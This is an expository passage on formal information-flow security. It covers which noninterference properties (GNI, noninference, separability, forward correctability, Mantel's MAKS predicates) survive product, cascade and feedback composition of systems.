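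David Rosenthal, one of the Romulus authors, then found simpler conditions for a common type of program, which takes one input at a time from a queue, produces some outputs and waits for the next. It is enough to show that each output has the right level and that high information does not enter the low-level data kept for later inputs. The Romulus software generates these conditions from a description of the program, and the user proves them with a theorem prover. Millen (1995) gave a state-based formulation of forward correctability and a mechanical check for small systems. The check uses regular expressions, a notation for patterns in sequences.

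### Later comparisons

A stronger security property can take less computation to verify automatically than a weaker one. *The Complexity of Synchronous Notions of Information Flow Security* (Cassez, van der Meyden and Zhang, 2014) compares a version of restrictiveness with two other properties, for finite machines in which the high and low users act at the same time and share a clock. The first, nondeducibility on inputs, is the paper's version of deducibility security. Wittbold and Johnson proposed the second, nondeducibility on strategies, in 1990. It requires that the low user's possible views stay the same whatever strategy the high user follows, including strategies that react to what the high user sees.

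In this model, restrictiveness implies nondeducibility on strategies, which implies nondeducibility on inputs, and neither implication holds in reverse. Checking restrictiveness takes time polynomial in the size of the machine. Checking nondeducibility on inputs is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with polynomial memory. Checking nondeducibility on strategies is EXPSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest solvable with exponential memory.

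The difference is that restrictiveness can be checked one step at a time. A program can start with all pairs of states that look alike to the low user, then repeatedly remove any pair whose next steps cannot be matched until there are none left to remove. A machine with n states has at most n² pairs. The nondeducibility properties require the checker to track sets of possible histories, and there can be far more of these sets than states.

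In exchange for this saving, restrictiveness rejects some secure machines. Cassez and colleagues give an example in which no high strategy affects what the low user may see, yet the machine is not restrictive. The machine that chooses early between 0 and 1 is also not restrictive, for a similar reason.

The relationship between restrictiveness and other definitions also depends on how one models a system. Van der Meyden and Zhang (2008), in *A Comparison of Semantic Models for Noninterference*, compared two kinds of state machine with process algebra, a notation for describing communicating processes. For machines without a shared clock, they proved that the two nondeducibility properties are equivalent. Restrictiveness also has the same meaning in both kinds of state machine. But they found two reasonable ways to translate the machines into process algebra, and restrictiveness matched an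 existing process-algebra definition under only one. They had to define a new property for the other.

They trace the mismatch to how the two notations treat observation. In a state machine, users cannot avoid seeing what the machine shows them, whereas process algebra commonly treats an observation as an action the user may decline. An engineer who moves a model from one notation to the other may therefore test a different property under a similar name.

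Research in process algebra has also found that composability requires conditions on a system's individual states. According to *Noninterference Analysis of Reversible Systems* (2023), only the "local" ones among the properties it examines are compositional. These constrain every state the system can reach, much as restrictiveness does, and parallel composition preserves them under certain conditions. A choice between two processes, in which the system runs one and discards the other, preserves none of the properties examined.

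Like GNI, restrictiveness can be lost in refinement, when a programmer settles choices that a design left open and so removes traces. *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (2025) addresses this problem for unwinding conditions, which are step-by-step requirements on states, much like the input and output conditions. It counts an implementation as a security-preserving refinement only if the implementation meets every unwinding condition that the abstract design met.

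## Which connections preserve which properties

By the early 1990s, researchers knew of a few properties that survive hook-up and many that do not, but the positive results covered only systems that all had the same property. McLean wanted a theory covering any two properties and any kind of connection. He based it on the observation that each of the usual possibilistic properties requires that, if two traces are possible, a certain mixture of them is possible too.

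### Mixing two traces

A selective interleaving function builds a third trace from two given traces, t₁ and t₂. In McLean's model, a trace records the high input, low input, high output and low output at every step, with a blank where nothing happens. Each function has a type, which assigns a number to each of these four parts. The function copies parts numbered 1 from t₁ and parts numbered 2 from t₂, and it may put anything in parts numbered 0. A system is closed under a type if, for any two of its traces, some function of that type builds a trace that also belongs to the system.

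Four security properties fit this pattern:

| Property | High input | High output | Low input and output | Choice of t₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | from t₁ | from t₁ | from t₂ | any trace |
| GNI | from t₁ | free | from t₂ | any trace |
| Noninference | from t₁ (blank) | from t₁ (blank) | from t₂ | silent trace only |
| Generalized noninference | from t₁ (blank) | free | from t₂ | silent trace only |

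Noninference, which Colin O'Halloran proposed in 1990, requires that deleting all high events from a possible trace leaves a possible trace. The high part is then the silent trace, in which nothing happens. McLean's generalized noninference requires only that each low view be possible without high inputs. High outputs may remain or change. McLean's separability is much stricter, requiring that any high activity be possible alongside any low activity, as if the high and low users had separate machines.

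The order of strength follows from the table. Separability implies GNI, and noninference implies generalized noninference, because the first property in each pair takes the high output from t₁ and the second leaves it free. If the system can stay silent, separability also implies noninference, and GNI implies generalized noninference, because mixtures with every trace include those with the silent trace.

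GNI and noninference do not imply each other. Suppose a machine prints public notices and must write a secret log entry about each notice before it prints the next. It satisfies GNI because it takes no high inputs. But it fails noninference, because deleting the log entries leaves a trace that the machine cannot produce, with two notices printed and no log entry between them. A machine described below satisfies noninference but fails GNI, and it leaks secret information.

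### What survives each connection

McLean proved that a product is closed under a combined type exactly when each component is closed under its own part of that type. The components exchange no messages, so each can form its mixture independently.

In a cascade, the second system has to accept whatever the first one sends. McLean gives an example with two machines that both pass low input straight through to low output. The first also adds the high and low inputs and sends the sum as its high output. The second multiplies that sum by the low input. If h is the high input and l the low input, the high user receives (h + l) × l. Changing h changes the sum and the product, but the low output is still l.

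Every cascade preserves GNI for the same reason. The first system corrects its high outputs, and the second receives them as changed high inputs, for which GNI guarantees a correction. Nothing goes back to the first system, so the process ends there. McLean proved this for his version of GNI, which has no timing condition. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that the property composes whenever there is no feedback.

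The next table shows what happens when both systems have the same property. It includes the perfect security property, which Zakinthinos and Lee introduced in 1997 and which is defined below.

| Property of both systems | Product | Cascade | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | survives | survives | survives |
| Perfect security property | survives | survives | survives |
| Noninference | survives | survives | survives |
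| GNI | survives | survives | can fail |
| Generalized noninference | survives | can fail | can fail |

In 1994, McLean listed generalized noninference as a property that cascading preserves. Zakinthinos and Lee point out that this is wrong and that McLean corrected it in the journal version of his theory, *A general theory of composition for a class of "possibilistic" properties* (1996).

Connecting two machines that each satisfy generalized noninference can produce a system that does not. Suppose the first machine sends a high 1 if it has received a high input and a high 0 if it has not, then sends the low signal *go*. After *go*, the second machine prints the last high message it received before the signal, or either digit if it received none. Each machine satisfies the property by itself, because *go* can occur without high input to the first machine and either digit can appear without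 high input to the second. Once they are connected, though, the second machine always receives a high message before *go*, so it prints 1 only if the first machine received a high input from outside.

Zakinthinos and Lee attribute the error to unstated assumptions about which traces the mixing rules apply to. Generalized noninference provides mixtures only with the silent trace, so it establishes only how the second machine could behave if it received no high messages. But in this example, the first machine sends the second a high message even when the high users do nothing.

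The example also refutes McLean's rule of thumb that if one system satisfies a property and another satisfies the same property or a stronger one, their cascade satisfies the first property. The first machine satisfies GNI and the second satisfies noninference, both of which are stronger than generalized noninference, but their cascade does not satisfy generalized noninference.

When one system feeds another, their order affects whether the combined system satisfies generalized noninference. Mantel proved that it does if the first system satisfies noninference and the second satisfies generalized noninference, because the first can avoid sending high-level messages. The combined system also satisfies it if the first system satisfies generalized noninference and the second satisfies generalized noninterference (GNI), because the second can adjust to whatever high-level messages arrive.

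### Why feedback causes trouble

In McCullough's *nothing to cancel* example, the first component sends messages to the second, the second replies, and the second also prints output for people outside. The example did not show which of these three features caused the leak. A cascade can have the first and third but not the second, and it preserves GNI. McLean concluded that the replies must be the cause.

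Since the front end in his feedback construction takes two steps for each step of the back end, a front-end trace s₁ and a back-end trace s₂ fit together if, for every i,

out(s₁)[2i − 1] = in(s₂)[i]  and  out(s₂)[i] = in(s₁)[2i].

The first equation means that the back end receives what the front end sends, and the second means that the front end receives the back end's replies. A cascade has only the first kind of condition.

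Suppose we try to build the mixture that GNI requires from two traces of the connected system. The front end has a suitable mixture, but it may contain new high outputs. The back end has a trace that accepts those outputs, but its replies may differ from the ones in the front end's mixture. A front-end trace that accepts the new replies may contain different outputs, and then the back end needs another trace. Requiring the traces to match in both directions rules out many combinations that a cascade would allow, including some of the mixtures that GNI requires.

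Separability avoids this problem because its type has no free entries. The mixture takes every high message from one joint trace and every low message from the other. The two components' traces matched on those messages before the mixing, so they still match afterward. Noninference works the same way, except that all the high messages are removed.

Feedback does not always break GNI. McLean describes a machine that copies low input to low output and answers any high input with a random high output. Two of these machines connected in feedback still satisfy GNI, because each can produce whatever high output the other's trace requires. When the type has free entries, the result depends on what the particular machines can do.

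McLean also explains why one cannot simply extend his proof for cascades one step at a time. Such a proof would establish the first of these statements, but GNI needs the second:

1. For every time i, there is a pair of traces that fit together up to time i.
2. There is a pair of traces that fit together at every time i.

The first does not imply the second, just as every whole number has a larger one but no whole number is larger than all the others. In McCullough's example, suppose a high message is in the loop and both components are to print *nothing to cancel*. For any time i, we can choose traces in which *cancel* comes after i, and the components can pass the message back and forth consistently until it comes. But when *cancel* comes, however late that is, each component must have answered the message in its own trace, which cannot be true of both.

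Feedback can fail even when all traces are finite. The counting machines reach a contradiction at *stop*, after finitely many events. An observer who sees *cancel* at a particular moment also knows that no consistent pair of traces could have continued past it. The basic problem is that the traces must fit in both directions, and the argument about limits shows why repairing them step by step may never produce a joint trace.

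The same reasoning explains why security properties tend to fail when designers combine the trace sets of two systems directly. Suppose one system always holds the secret 0 and prints 0, while another always holds 1 and prints 1. Each has a single trace and satisfies GNI. Their union is the one-bit machine that always prints its secret, which violates GNI because it contains new pairs of traces without the mixtures of them that GNI requires.

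Intersection can remove mixtures of traces. It still preserves separability, because any two traces have only one mixture of the required kind, and both systems must already contain it. It may not preserve GNI, because the two systems may use different corrections, neither of which belongs to both systems.

### Loops that preserve GNI

Avoiding feedback is impractical in most networks, so Zakinthinos and Lee looked for loops that preserve GNI. As Mantel describes it, the method in their 1995 paper puts a delay component into every loop that carries high events. This component delays feedback until after the next low event. Between two low events, messages therefore travel through the loop in only one direction, much as in a cascade.

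In the counting-machine example, suppose B's messages to A pass through a relay, while A still sends directly to B. Suppose also that one outside message reached A, and that A printed *odd* and B printed *even*. If that message is deleted, A can keep its total odd by sending B a high message m. B can then make its own total even again by sending a high message n. Without the relay, n would reach A at once and change its total. With the relay, n arrives after *stop*, when A no longer counts it, so both machines can print the same words as before.

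In 1996 Zakinthinos and Lee proved that GNI can fail only when two components feed each other directly. According to Mantel, GNI therefore survives if every feedback path contains at least three components, no matter how long the delay is. The relay only needs to be able to hold messages until after *stop*.

Mantel calls this result "astonishing" and derives it as a special case of his own theorem. His proof relies on each event belonging to at most two components, normally a sender and a receiver. A third component in the loop takes no part in a low event between the other two, so it can postpone its correction until after that event.

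A relay that usually forwards messages at once leaves much of the leak, even though the system satisfies GNI. Occasional delays had the same effect in the *nothing to cancel* example. If the relay always waits until after *stop*, B can choose its last messages at random without affecting A, and comparing the words reveals nothing.

For components that feed each other directly, Zakinthinos and Lee gave necessary and sufficient conditions for the combined system to satisfy GNI, and they turned their theorems into a procedure for designers. Their analysis concerns conditions that high activity can make true or false and that affect what happens at a low event. One example would be whether B's total is even when *stop* arrives. Mantel objects that they never formally define terms such as "high-level state" or what it means for a condition to be "made true". Without those definitions, two engineers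 could apply the procedure to the same system and disagree about the result.

### A composable property that permits leaks

Connecting two systems that satisfy noninference gives a system that also satisfies it. If the high events are deleted from any trace of the connected system, what remains of each component's part is still a possible trace of that component, because the component satisfies noninference. The two parts still fit together because the same messages were deleted from both, so the result is a trace of the connected system.

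A machine can satisfy noninference and still leak secrets, so this proof doesn't show that noninference is a good definition of security. Suppose a machine prints one public bit. If a high user has entered a bit by then, the machine prints that bit, and otherwise it prints either 0 or 1. Deleting the high input always leaves a possible trace, since the machine could have printed the same bit without it. The machine therefore satisfies noninference, but a Trojan horse that enters a bit in time can send it to an accomplice without error.

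Noninference hides only the fact that high activity took place. An observer who sees 1 cannot tell whether the high user entered anything, but knows that the user did not enter 0 before the machine printed. McLean says that the property allows the insertion of a high input to influence low output. Noninference is also sometimes too strict, since the machine with the secret log fails it despite having no high input to reveal. Being composable does not make a property a good one, because even a property that every system satisfies is composable.

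Nondeducibility on strategies guards against every strategy of the high user. McLean reports that asynchronous composition, in which the components share no clock, preserves it. But Mantel notes that researchers have shown it to be equivalent to noninference in trace models, so it must also accept the leaky machine.

Without a shared clock, the machine satisfies nondeducibility on strategies because a strategy does not control when the machine acts. Even if the high user's strategy is to enter 0 immediately, the machine may print 1 before the 0 arrives. With a shared clock, the high user can be sure of entering the bit first, and the machine fails the property. An engineer therefore needs to know the model as well as the name of the property to tell what a composition theorem protects.

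### The perfect security property

Zakinthinos and Lee replaced mixtures of two traces with low-level equivalent sets, in which all traces look the same to the low observer. They define a security property as a requirement that every such set must meet. Noninference requires each set to contain a trace with no high events, and generalized noninference requires one with no high inputs. GNI requires each set to contain traces that interleave every sequence of high inputs with the low events in every possible way. Separability requires the same for every sequence of high events the system can produce, including outputs.

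McLean thought it less serious than it might seem that separability rules out a secret log of low events, since high users can be allowed to read the low channels themselves. But Zakinthinos and Lee wanted a property that would block every flow from high to low and nothing else. Their perfect security property has two conditions:

- Deleting all high events from a trace leaves a trace.
- If β, α is a trace, α contains no high events, and a high event e can follow β, then β, e, α is also a trace.

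The second condition lets low events determine which high events are possible. For example, a log entry can follow a notice but not precede it, so the property never requires an entry before its notice, whereas separability does. If high inputs are always possible, the second condition also implies GNI, because one can insert any sequence of high inputs one at a time, from the beginning of the trace to the end.

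To prove that the property composes, suppose that β, α and β, e are both traces of the connected system, where α has no high events and e is high. If e does not belong to a component, that component's share of β, e, α is the same as its share of β, α, which it can perform because β, α is a trace. If e belongs to the component, it can perform e after its share of β, and by the second condition it can then continue with its share of α. Both components can therefore perform their shares, so β, e, α is a trace of the connected system. The first condition holds by the same argument as for noninference.

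This proof works under feedback because inserting e requires no corrections. All later events stay the same, so neither component sends the other a new message. Because it allows no corrections, the perfect security property also rejects some useful machines. Counting machine A is restrictive but does not satisfy the property, because it can begin with a high output o but cannot produce ⟨o, stop, even⟩. The property protects the messages A generates itself as well as those that high users enter.

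Zakinthinos and Lee say their property is the weakest one that prevents all flow from high to low. Whether this is true depends on what counts as a flow. The machine that must log each notice before printing the next fails the first condition, because the notices cannot appear without the log entries. The low observer can infer that an entry exists, but only because the notices caused it. Zakinthinos and Lee call a system secure if it only keeps such a journal. Their proof that the property is the weakest covers systems that fail the second condition but not those that fail only the first. A machine whose log may fall behind meets both conditions.

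### Properties that McLean's types cannot express

McLean's composition theorems apply only to properties that his types can express. With one high and one low user, each of the four parts of a trace has three options, so there are 3⁴ = 81 types. Halpern and Petride proved that none of them expresses nondeducibility on strategies in a model with a shared clock.

They also considered double GNI, which combines ordinary GNI with its reverse, so that high activity must be independent of low inputs as well. A type can express either half, but no type expresses both together. Separability, the obvious candidate, is stronger than double GNI. Suppose that the high input, low input, high output and low output are each a bit that never changes, and that 15 of the 16 combinations are possible. The missing one has both high bits equal to 1 and both low bits equal to 0. This system satisfies double GNI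 because each half of the property leaves one output free, and changing that output avoids the missing combination. It fails separability, which requires the missing combination.

The properties that types can express are not, in general, closed under "and" or "or". The lack of closure under "and" sometimes doesn't matter for composition, because a connection that preserves two properties separately also preserves their conjunction. But a connection can also preserve a conjunction without preserving each of its parts. For example, forward correctability consists of GNI and two further conditions, and feedback preserves forward correctability but not GNI. Mantel points out that McLean's functions are poorly suited to properties like forward correctability, which concern changes at particular points in a trace.

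Halpern and Petride then dropped the restriction to types and allowed any set of functions. This makes nondeducibility on strategies expressible. It also makes every security property expressible when the set of possible traces is countable, and in many other cases. However, the general construction gives each acceptable system its own function, under which no other system is closed. One must therefore already know which systems are acceptable, and they acknowledge that this defeats the purpose. They treated double GNI more uniformly by letting a function return a set of traces instead of a single one.

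Zakinthinos and Lee claimed that selective interleaving functions cannot express the perfect security property. Halpern and Petride believe this is true of types, but they found a single, more general function that expresses the property. Given the traces (β, α) and (β, e) from the second condition, it returns (β, e, α). For any other pair, it returns the first trace without its high events.

They also found a gap in Zakinthinos and Lee's theory. Suppose one system has a single trace, in which all public values are 0, and another has a single trace, in which they are all 1. The theory can express the property of being the first system and the property of being the second, but not the property of being either one. A system with both traces would wrongly pass, because it has the same two low-level equivalent sets and each is acceptable by itself.

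## Mantel's building blocks for security properties

Every kind of connection preserves forward correctability, but McLean's types cannot express it. Heiko Mantel built a framework, the Modular Assembly Kit for Security Properties (MAKS), that covers it and most of the other properties. He introduced it in *Possibilistic Definitions of Security* (2000), added a theory of composition in 2002, and gave the full version in his doctoral thesis, *A uniform framework for the formal specification and verification of information flow* (2003).

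Mantel defines a security property in two parts. The first, a view, specifies which events must stay secret from a given observer. The second is a set of simple conditions on traces, which he calls basic security predicates, that define what keeping those events secret means. Proving how a single predicate behaves under composition helps in analyzing every property that contains it.

### Views

A view sorts the events of a system into three sets, (V, N, C). The observer sees the events in V. The events in C are confidential, so the observer must learn nothing about them. The events in N are neither visible nor confidential, so the observer may work out that they happened. Corrections may add or remove only events in N.

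Two views are enough for the properties discussed so far:

- Under the first view, only high inputs are confidential. Low events are visible, and all other high events belong to N.
- Under the second, all high events are confidential, low events are visible, and N is empty.

The choice of predicates depends on what needs protecting. Protecting the inputs is enough if the high outputs only repeat or process what high users have entered. If the system generates its own secrets, such as encryption keys, the outputs need protection too. A system with more than two levels has one view for each group of users, and it must satisfy the chosen predicates under every view.

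### The six predicates

Mantel's 2002 paper uses six predicates. Each describes a perturbation of a possible trace and requires that permitted corrections can make the result a possible trace again. In the examples below, c is confidential, v is visible and n is neither.

| Predicate | Perturbation | Where corrections may go | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R (removal) | delete all confidential events | anywhere | ⟨c, v, c⟩ becomes ⟨v⟩ or ⟨n, v⟩ |
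| BSD (backwards strict deletion) | delete the last confidential event | after the change | ⟨n, c, v⟩ becomes ⟨n, v⟩ or ⟨n, n, v⟩, but not ⟨v⟩ |
| BSI (backwards strict insertion) | insert a confidential event that no other confidential event follows | after the change | ⟨n, v⟩ becomes ⟨n, c, v⟩ or ⟨n, c, n, v⟩ |
| BSIA (insertion of admissible events) | as for BSI, but only where the event is admissible | after the change | if ⟨c⟩ is a trace, ⟨v⟩ becomes ⟨c, v⟩ or ⟨c, n, v⟩ |
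| FCD (forward correctable deletion) | delete the last confidential event when a visible event directly follows it | after the visible event | ⟨c, v⟩ becomes ⟨v⟩ or ⟨v, n⟩, but not ⟨n, v⟩ |
| FCI (forward correctable insertion) | insert a confidential event directly before a visible one | after the visible event | ⟨v⟩ becomes ⟨c, v⟩ or ⟨c, v, n⟩, but not ⟨c, n, v⟩ |

The deletion predicates stop the observer from concluding that a confidential event must have happened, and the insertion predicates from concluding that one cannot have happened. "Backwards strict" means that the correction does not alter anything before the change.

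In symbols, BSI requires that if β, α is a trace and α contains no confidential events, then for every confidential event c there is a trace

β, c, α′  with  α′|V = α|V  and  α′|C = ⟨⟩.

BSIA adds a parameter ρ, which is a set of events. The event c is admissible after β if the system has a trace in which some sequence γ is followed by c, and γ and β contain the same events from ρ in the same order. BSIA requires the insertion only when c is admissible, so it suits systems that cannot accept every event at every moment.

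FCD and FCI have three parameters. Υ contains the confidential events they apply to, ∇ contains the visible events, and Δ contains the events in N that may still occur between the change and the visible event. The table shows the strictest case, in which Δ is empty. If Δ contains all of N, FCI follows from BSI and FCD follows from BSD.

### Assembling the known properties

Mantel proved that the following combinations are equivalent to properties from the literature. Here I is the set of all inputs and E is the set of all events.

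| Property | Confidential events | Predicates |
|---|---|---|
| Generalized noninference | high inputs | R |
| GNI | high inputs | BSD and BSI |
| Forward correctability | high inputs | BSD, BSI, FCD and FCI, with ∇ = Υ = I and Δ empty |
| Noninference | all high events | R |
| Perfect security property | all high events | BSD and BSIA with ρ = E |
| Nondeducibility on outputs | all high events | BSD and BSIA with ρ = high events and low user inputs |
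| Separability | all high events | BSD and BSIA with ρ = high events |

Joshua Guttman and Mark Nadel proposed nondeducibility on outputs in 1988. Like separability and the perfect security property, it protects high outputs as well as high inputs.

These three properties differ only in ρ, which explains why separability rejects the machine whose secret log may fall behind, while the perfect security property accepts it. In this machine, a log entry c can follow a notice v but cannot come first. Under the perfect security property, ρ contains every event, so c is admissible at the start only if ⟨c⟩ is a trace. Since ⟨c⟩ is not a trace, the property requires nothing there. Under separability, ρ contains only high events. Neither ⟨⟩ nor ⟨v⟩ contains a high event, so the two traces look the same. Because c can follow ⟨v⟩, it is also admissible at the start. Separability therefore requires the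 trace ⟨c, v⟩, which the machine cannot produce.

A larger ρ makes fewer events admissible and so gives a weaker property. Separability therefore implies nondeducibility on outputs, which implies the perfect security property. Repeatedly deleting the last confidential event removes all of them, so BSD implies R, and the perfect security property therefore implies noninference.

The table also shows that separability implies GNI only under input totality, meaning that the system accepts high inputs at any time. For example, a machine whose only high events are inputs, and which never accepts any of them, satisfies separability because none of these inputs is ever admissible. But it fails GNI because BSI requires a trace containing a high input.

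In *The Framework of Selective Interleaving Functions and the Modular Assembly Kit*, Mantel (2005) compared his predicates with McLean's types. He proved that the types can express only R alone, or R together with a version of BSIA that uses ρ = C and allows corrections anywhere. They therefore cannot express properties that use a different ρ, require insertions whether or not the event is admissible, or forbid changes to the past. To make the comparison, Mantel had to restate McLean's theory for traces of events and define some notions that McLean had introduced only by example. His result applies to that restatement and does not cover the more general functions that Halpern and Petride later allowed.

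### Testing the counting machine

The predicates locate the fault in B, the counting machine that prints *odd* or *even* after it receives *stop*. Its high input i is confidential and its high output o is in N. The visible events are *stop*, *odd* and *even*.

B satisfies GNI, so it satisfies BSD and BSI, which together are GNI. It fails FCI because ⟨stop, even⟩ is possible, but no trace that begins ⟨i, stop⟩ contains *even*. It also fails FCD because ⟨i, stop, odd⟩ is possible, but no trace that begins with *stop* later contains *odd*.

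B therefore passes if o belongs to Δ, because ⟨i, o, stop, even⟩ is then an acceptable correction, and fails otherwise. Forward correctability leaves o out of Δ because another machine might receive o.

Mantel, in *Unwinding Possibilistic Security Properties*, replaced such reasoning about whole traces with conditions on single steps. The engineer chooses a relation between states, in which s′ is related to s if s can match the visible behaviour that s′ can still show. For BSD, there are two things to check:

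- If a confidential event leads from s to s′, then s′ is related to s.
- If s₁′ is related to s₁ and takes a step that is not confidential, then s₁ can match it. It must reach a state to which the new state is related, through a sequence with the same visible events and no confidential ones.

For B, one can relate all states before *stop* to each other and, after *stop*, only states that have the same possible future low outputs. Suppose B receives *stop* when its total is even. From an odd total, B can match this step by sending o and then receiving *stop*, so the second check succeeds. The corresponding check for FCI allows nothing between i and *stop*. From an even total, ⟨stop⟩ leads to a state that prints *even* and ⟨i, stop⟩ to one that prints *odd*, so the check fails.

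### The generalized zipping lemma

Most of Mantel's composition proofs follow the same steps. They start from a trace of the connected system and change its confidential events. Each component satisfies the predicate, so its part of the trace can be corrected. But the corrected parts may no longer match. For example, one component may now send a message that does not appear in the other's part. The generalized zipping lemma gives conditions under which the two parts can still be joined into one trace.

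Suppose the components have jointly produced a trace τ, and λ is a sequence of visible events that the system should produce next. Suppose also that each component can continue with a sequence that contains its own events from λ and no confidential events. If the views match and one of four conditions holds, then by the lemma the system can continue τ with a sequence that has exactly the visible events λ and no confidential events.

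For the views to match, the components and the whole system must agree on which events are visible, and any event that is confidential in the whole must also be confidential in the components. A component may treat more events as confidential than the whole does. For example, B treats A's high messages as confidential inputs, although they are internal events in the connected pair and belong to N. No event may be in N for both components, so only the sender can add or drop a message as a correction.

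The four conditions concern whether one component's corrections disturb the other:

1. Neither component's corrections involve events of the other.
2. Only the second component's corrections can reach the first, and the first satisfies BSI.
3. Only the first component's corrections can reach the second, and the second satisfies BSI.
4. Corrections can pass both ways. Both components satisfy BSI and suitable forms of FCI, and at every shared visible event at least one of them can hold back its messages to the other until the event is over.

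The continuations contain no confidential events, so at the start neither component receives any secret messages from the other. The proof then inserts the messages that each component actually sends. Mantel's theorem for BSI also requires the components to satisfy BSD, because the proof uses BSD to remove the old messages from the continuations and BSI to insert the new ones.

When corrections can pass both ways, the proof deals with one visible event at a time. Suppose P and Q share the next visible event v, and P is the component that can hold back its messages.

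- P keeps the events that it already has before v.
- The proof inserts the messages that P sends before v into Q's continuation. BSI allows this, although Q may now send new messages to P.
- The proof inserts Q's messages into P's trace directly before v. FCI allows this and ensures that P sends Q no further messages until after v.
- P and Q now agree up to and including v, and the proof moves on to the next visible event.

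If only one component takes part in v, the other can delay its reaction until after v, so FCI is not needed. The counting machines fail at the third step, with B in the role of P, because B cannot delay its response to A's extra message until after *stop*.

### Three classes of composition results

Two of the conditions are mirror images of each other, so the lemma divides composition results into three classes.

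In the first class, corrections never pass between the components. This is true of a product, because its components are unconnected. Every property assembled from the six predicates therefore survives a product, though some need a few side conditions. It is also true when all high events are confidential, because nothing is left in N to use for corrections. Noninference, separability and the perfect security property therefore survive every connection. The same condition explains why generalized noninference survives a product and why noninference survives feedback, two results that had looked unrelated.

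Nondeducibility on outputs also belongs here, but composition preserves it only if the low users' inputs do not come from another component. Its ρ includes those inputs, so a component is required to accept an inserted high event only after a suitable history of low user inputs. If another component supplies these inputs, they are no longer user inputs of the whole system. The whole system would then have to accept the high event after other histories as well, which the component may not do.

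In the second class of connections, corrections pass in one direction. Cascading preserves GNI because the second system satisfies BSI and can therefore accept the first system's corrections. Generalized noninference guarantees only R, not BSI, which is why McLean's claim about it was mistaken.

Separability can replace BSI if the second system also accepts all inputs. A cascade from a system that satisfies GNI into such a system therefore satisfies GNI.

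Forward correctability belongs to the third class, in which corrections can pass both ways. Mantel classifies results by what a restriction achieves, whether it comes from how the systems are connected or from the security property, whereas McLean had classified them by the kind of connection.

### Weakened forward correctability

The zipping lemma requires less than forward correctability provides. The lemma needs BSI and FCI, and the theorems add BSD to clear the continuations, but neither uses FCD. FCI can also be weaker, because a component has to hold back its messages to avoid disturbing its partner but can make internal changes at any time.

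Mantel therefore defined weakened forward correctability as the conjunction of BSD, BSI and FCI. In this definition, high inputs are confidential, ∇ = Υ = I, and Δ contains all events that are neither inputs nor outputs. He proved that any system built from components with this property also has it, even when there is feedback between the components.

To show that the property is weaker than forward correctability, Mantel describes a machine that accepts one low input, but only after at least one high input or high output. The machine can send a high output only as its first event. If the high input is deleted from ⟨high input, low input⟩, the machine can still accept the low input by sending a high output first. It therefore satisfies BSD, but it violates FCD, which does not allow a new high output before the low input. FCI holds because an extra high input never prevents the machine from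 accepting the low one.

To illustrate the other change, suppose B can also add one to its total through a secret internal event, t. B then has the trace ⟨i, t, stop, even⟩. Forward correctability still rejects this version because t comes between i and *stop*, but weakened forward correctability rightly accepts it. When this version runs with A, it can correct its total without sending A anything, so the two printed words no longer reveal whether an outside message arrived.

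Weakened forward correctability contradicts Zakinthinos and Lee's 1996 claim that forward correctability is the weakest composable property that works only by preventing high activity from setting conditions on low inputs. Weakened forward correctability too adds to GNI only a requirement about high inputs that directly precede low inputs, yet it is composable and strictly weaker. Zakinthinos and Lee left some of their terms undefined, so they could perhaps have meant a narrower claim. But an engineer who relied on the claim would have rejected usable components.

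Mantel concluded that his property makes forward correctability obsolete, just as forward correctability had made restrictiveness obsolete. He argued that weaker properties are easier to verify. Weaker properties do leave less to prove, but they are not always easier to check automatically. For example, restrictiveness is stronger than the nondeducibility properties that Cassez and colleagues studied, yet it takes far less computation to check. Mantel left methods for verifying the new property to later work. *An Isabelle/HOL Formalization of the Modular Assembly Kit for Security Properties*, by Bračevac, Gay and colleagues, includes step-by-step conditions for all three of the property's predicates.

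### Properties that emerge from the connection

A component with no confidential events satisfies all six predicates. A component with no visible events satisfies R, BSD, FCD and FCI, and it also satisfies BSI if it can always accept confidential events. An engineer can therefore attach an untrusted program to the high side of a system without examining its code, if the program has no visible events and always accepts confidential ones. Restrictiveness allows much the same for confined programs.

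A connected system can also have a property that nobody has proved for its components. Mantel's theorem on this covers any number of components and makes four assumptions:

- Components share events only as messages, with one sender and one receiver.
- The components' views match the view of the whole system.
- Every component satisfies BSD and BSI.
- Between any two components, corrections pass in at most one direction.

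The whole system then satisfies BSD and BSI, and also certain forms of FCI that nobody had to check separately.

Mantel's example has three components in a ring. The first sends high messages to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Between any two components, corrections pass in only one direction, so joining the first and second is easy. But the third component receives high messages from this pair and sends others back, so corrections now pass both ways. BSD and BSI are no longer enough, and the proof needs FCI for the pair.

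The pair has it because of how the ring is arranged. Suppose a high message from the third component reaches the first component immediately before a low event that the third shares with one of the pair.

- If the low event involves the first component, the first may have to send a correction to the second before the event. The second takes no part in the event, so it can wait until afterwards before sending anything to the third.
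- If the low event involves the second component, the first takes no part in it and can wait before sending anything to the second.

In both cases, nothing new reaches the third component before the low event. Mantel uses this to show that GNI still holds when every feedback path contains at least three components.

In the counting-machine example, B does not satisfy even weakened forward correctability, because its correcting message n is an output. Suppose B's output for high messages is connected to a relay that accepts every message and can hold it for as long as necessary. The relay has no visible events, so it needs no security proof. In the combined system, n is an internal event, and ⟨i, n, stop, even⟩ is an acceptable correction. B and the relay together therefore satisfy weakened forward correctability, and connecting them to A in feedback is safe with respect to possibilistic properties.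 The combination would still fail the original forward correctability, because n comes before *stop*.

Zakinthinos and Lee had written about emergent properties in 1998, but in a simpler sense. If two systems have different properties that both imply a third, and a product preserves the third, then the product of the two systems has it. In Mantel's theorem, by contrast, the connected system gains a property that does not follow from the components' stated properties alone. Every component must still satisfy BSD and BSI, whether automatically or by proof.

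### What the framework leaves out

All six predicates are possibilistic, so a correction counts even if it almost never happens. For example, the repaired version of B can send one more high message after *stop* and before it prints. If it does so at random in only one run out of a hundred, it still satisfies forward correctability, because the message is always possible. But when it runs with A, an observer who compares the printed words can guess whether the number of outside messages was odd or even and be right 99% of the time. A Trojan horse can use this to send about 0.92 bits per run. For composition with probabilities, Mantel refers readers to work by Jan Jürjens, which covers only synchronous systems.

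Traces record the order of events but not how long they take. A delay that reveals a secret does not appear in the analysis unless the engineer adds events that mark the passage of time. Traces in the framework are also finite, though *I-MAKS* (Grewe, Mantel and colleagues, 2018) mentions a later variant for systems that never terminate.

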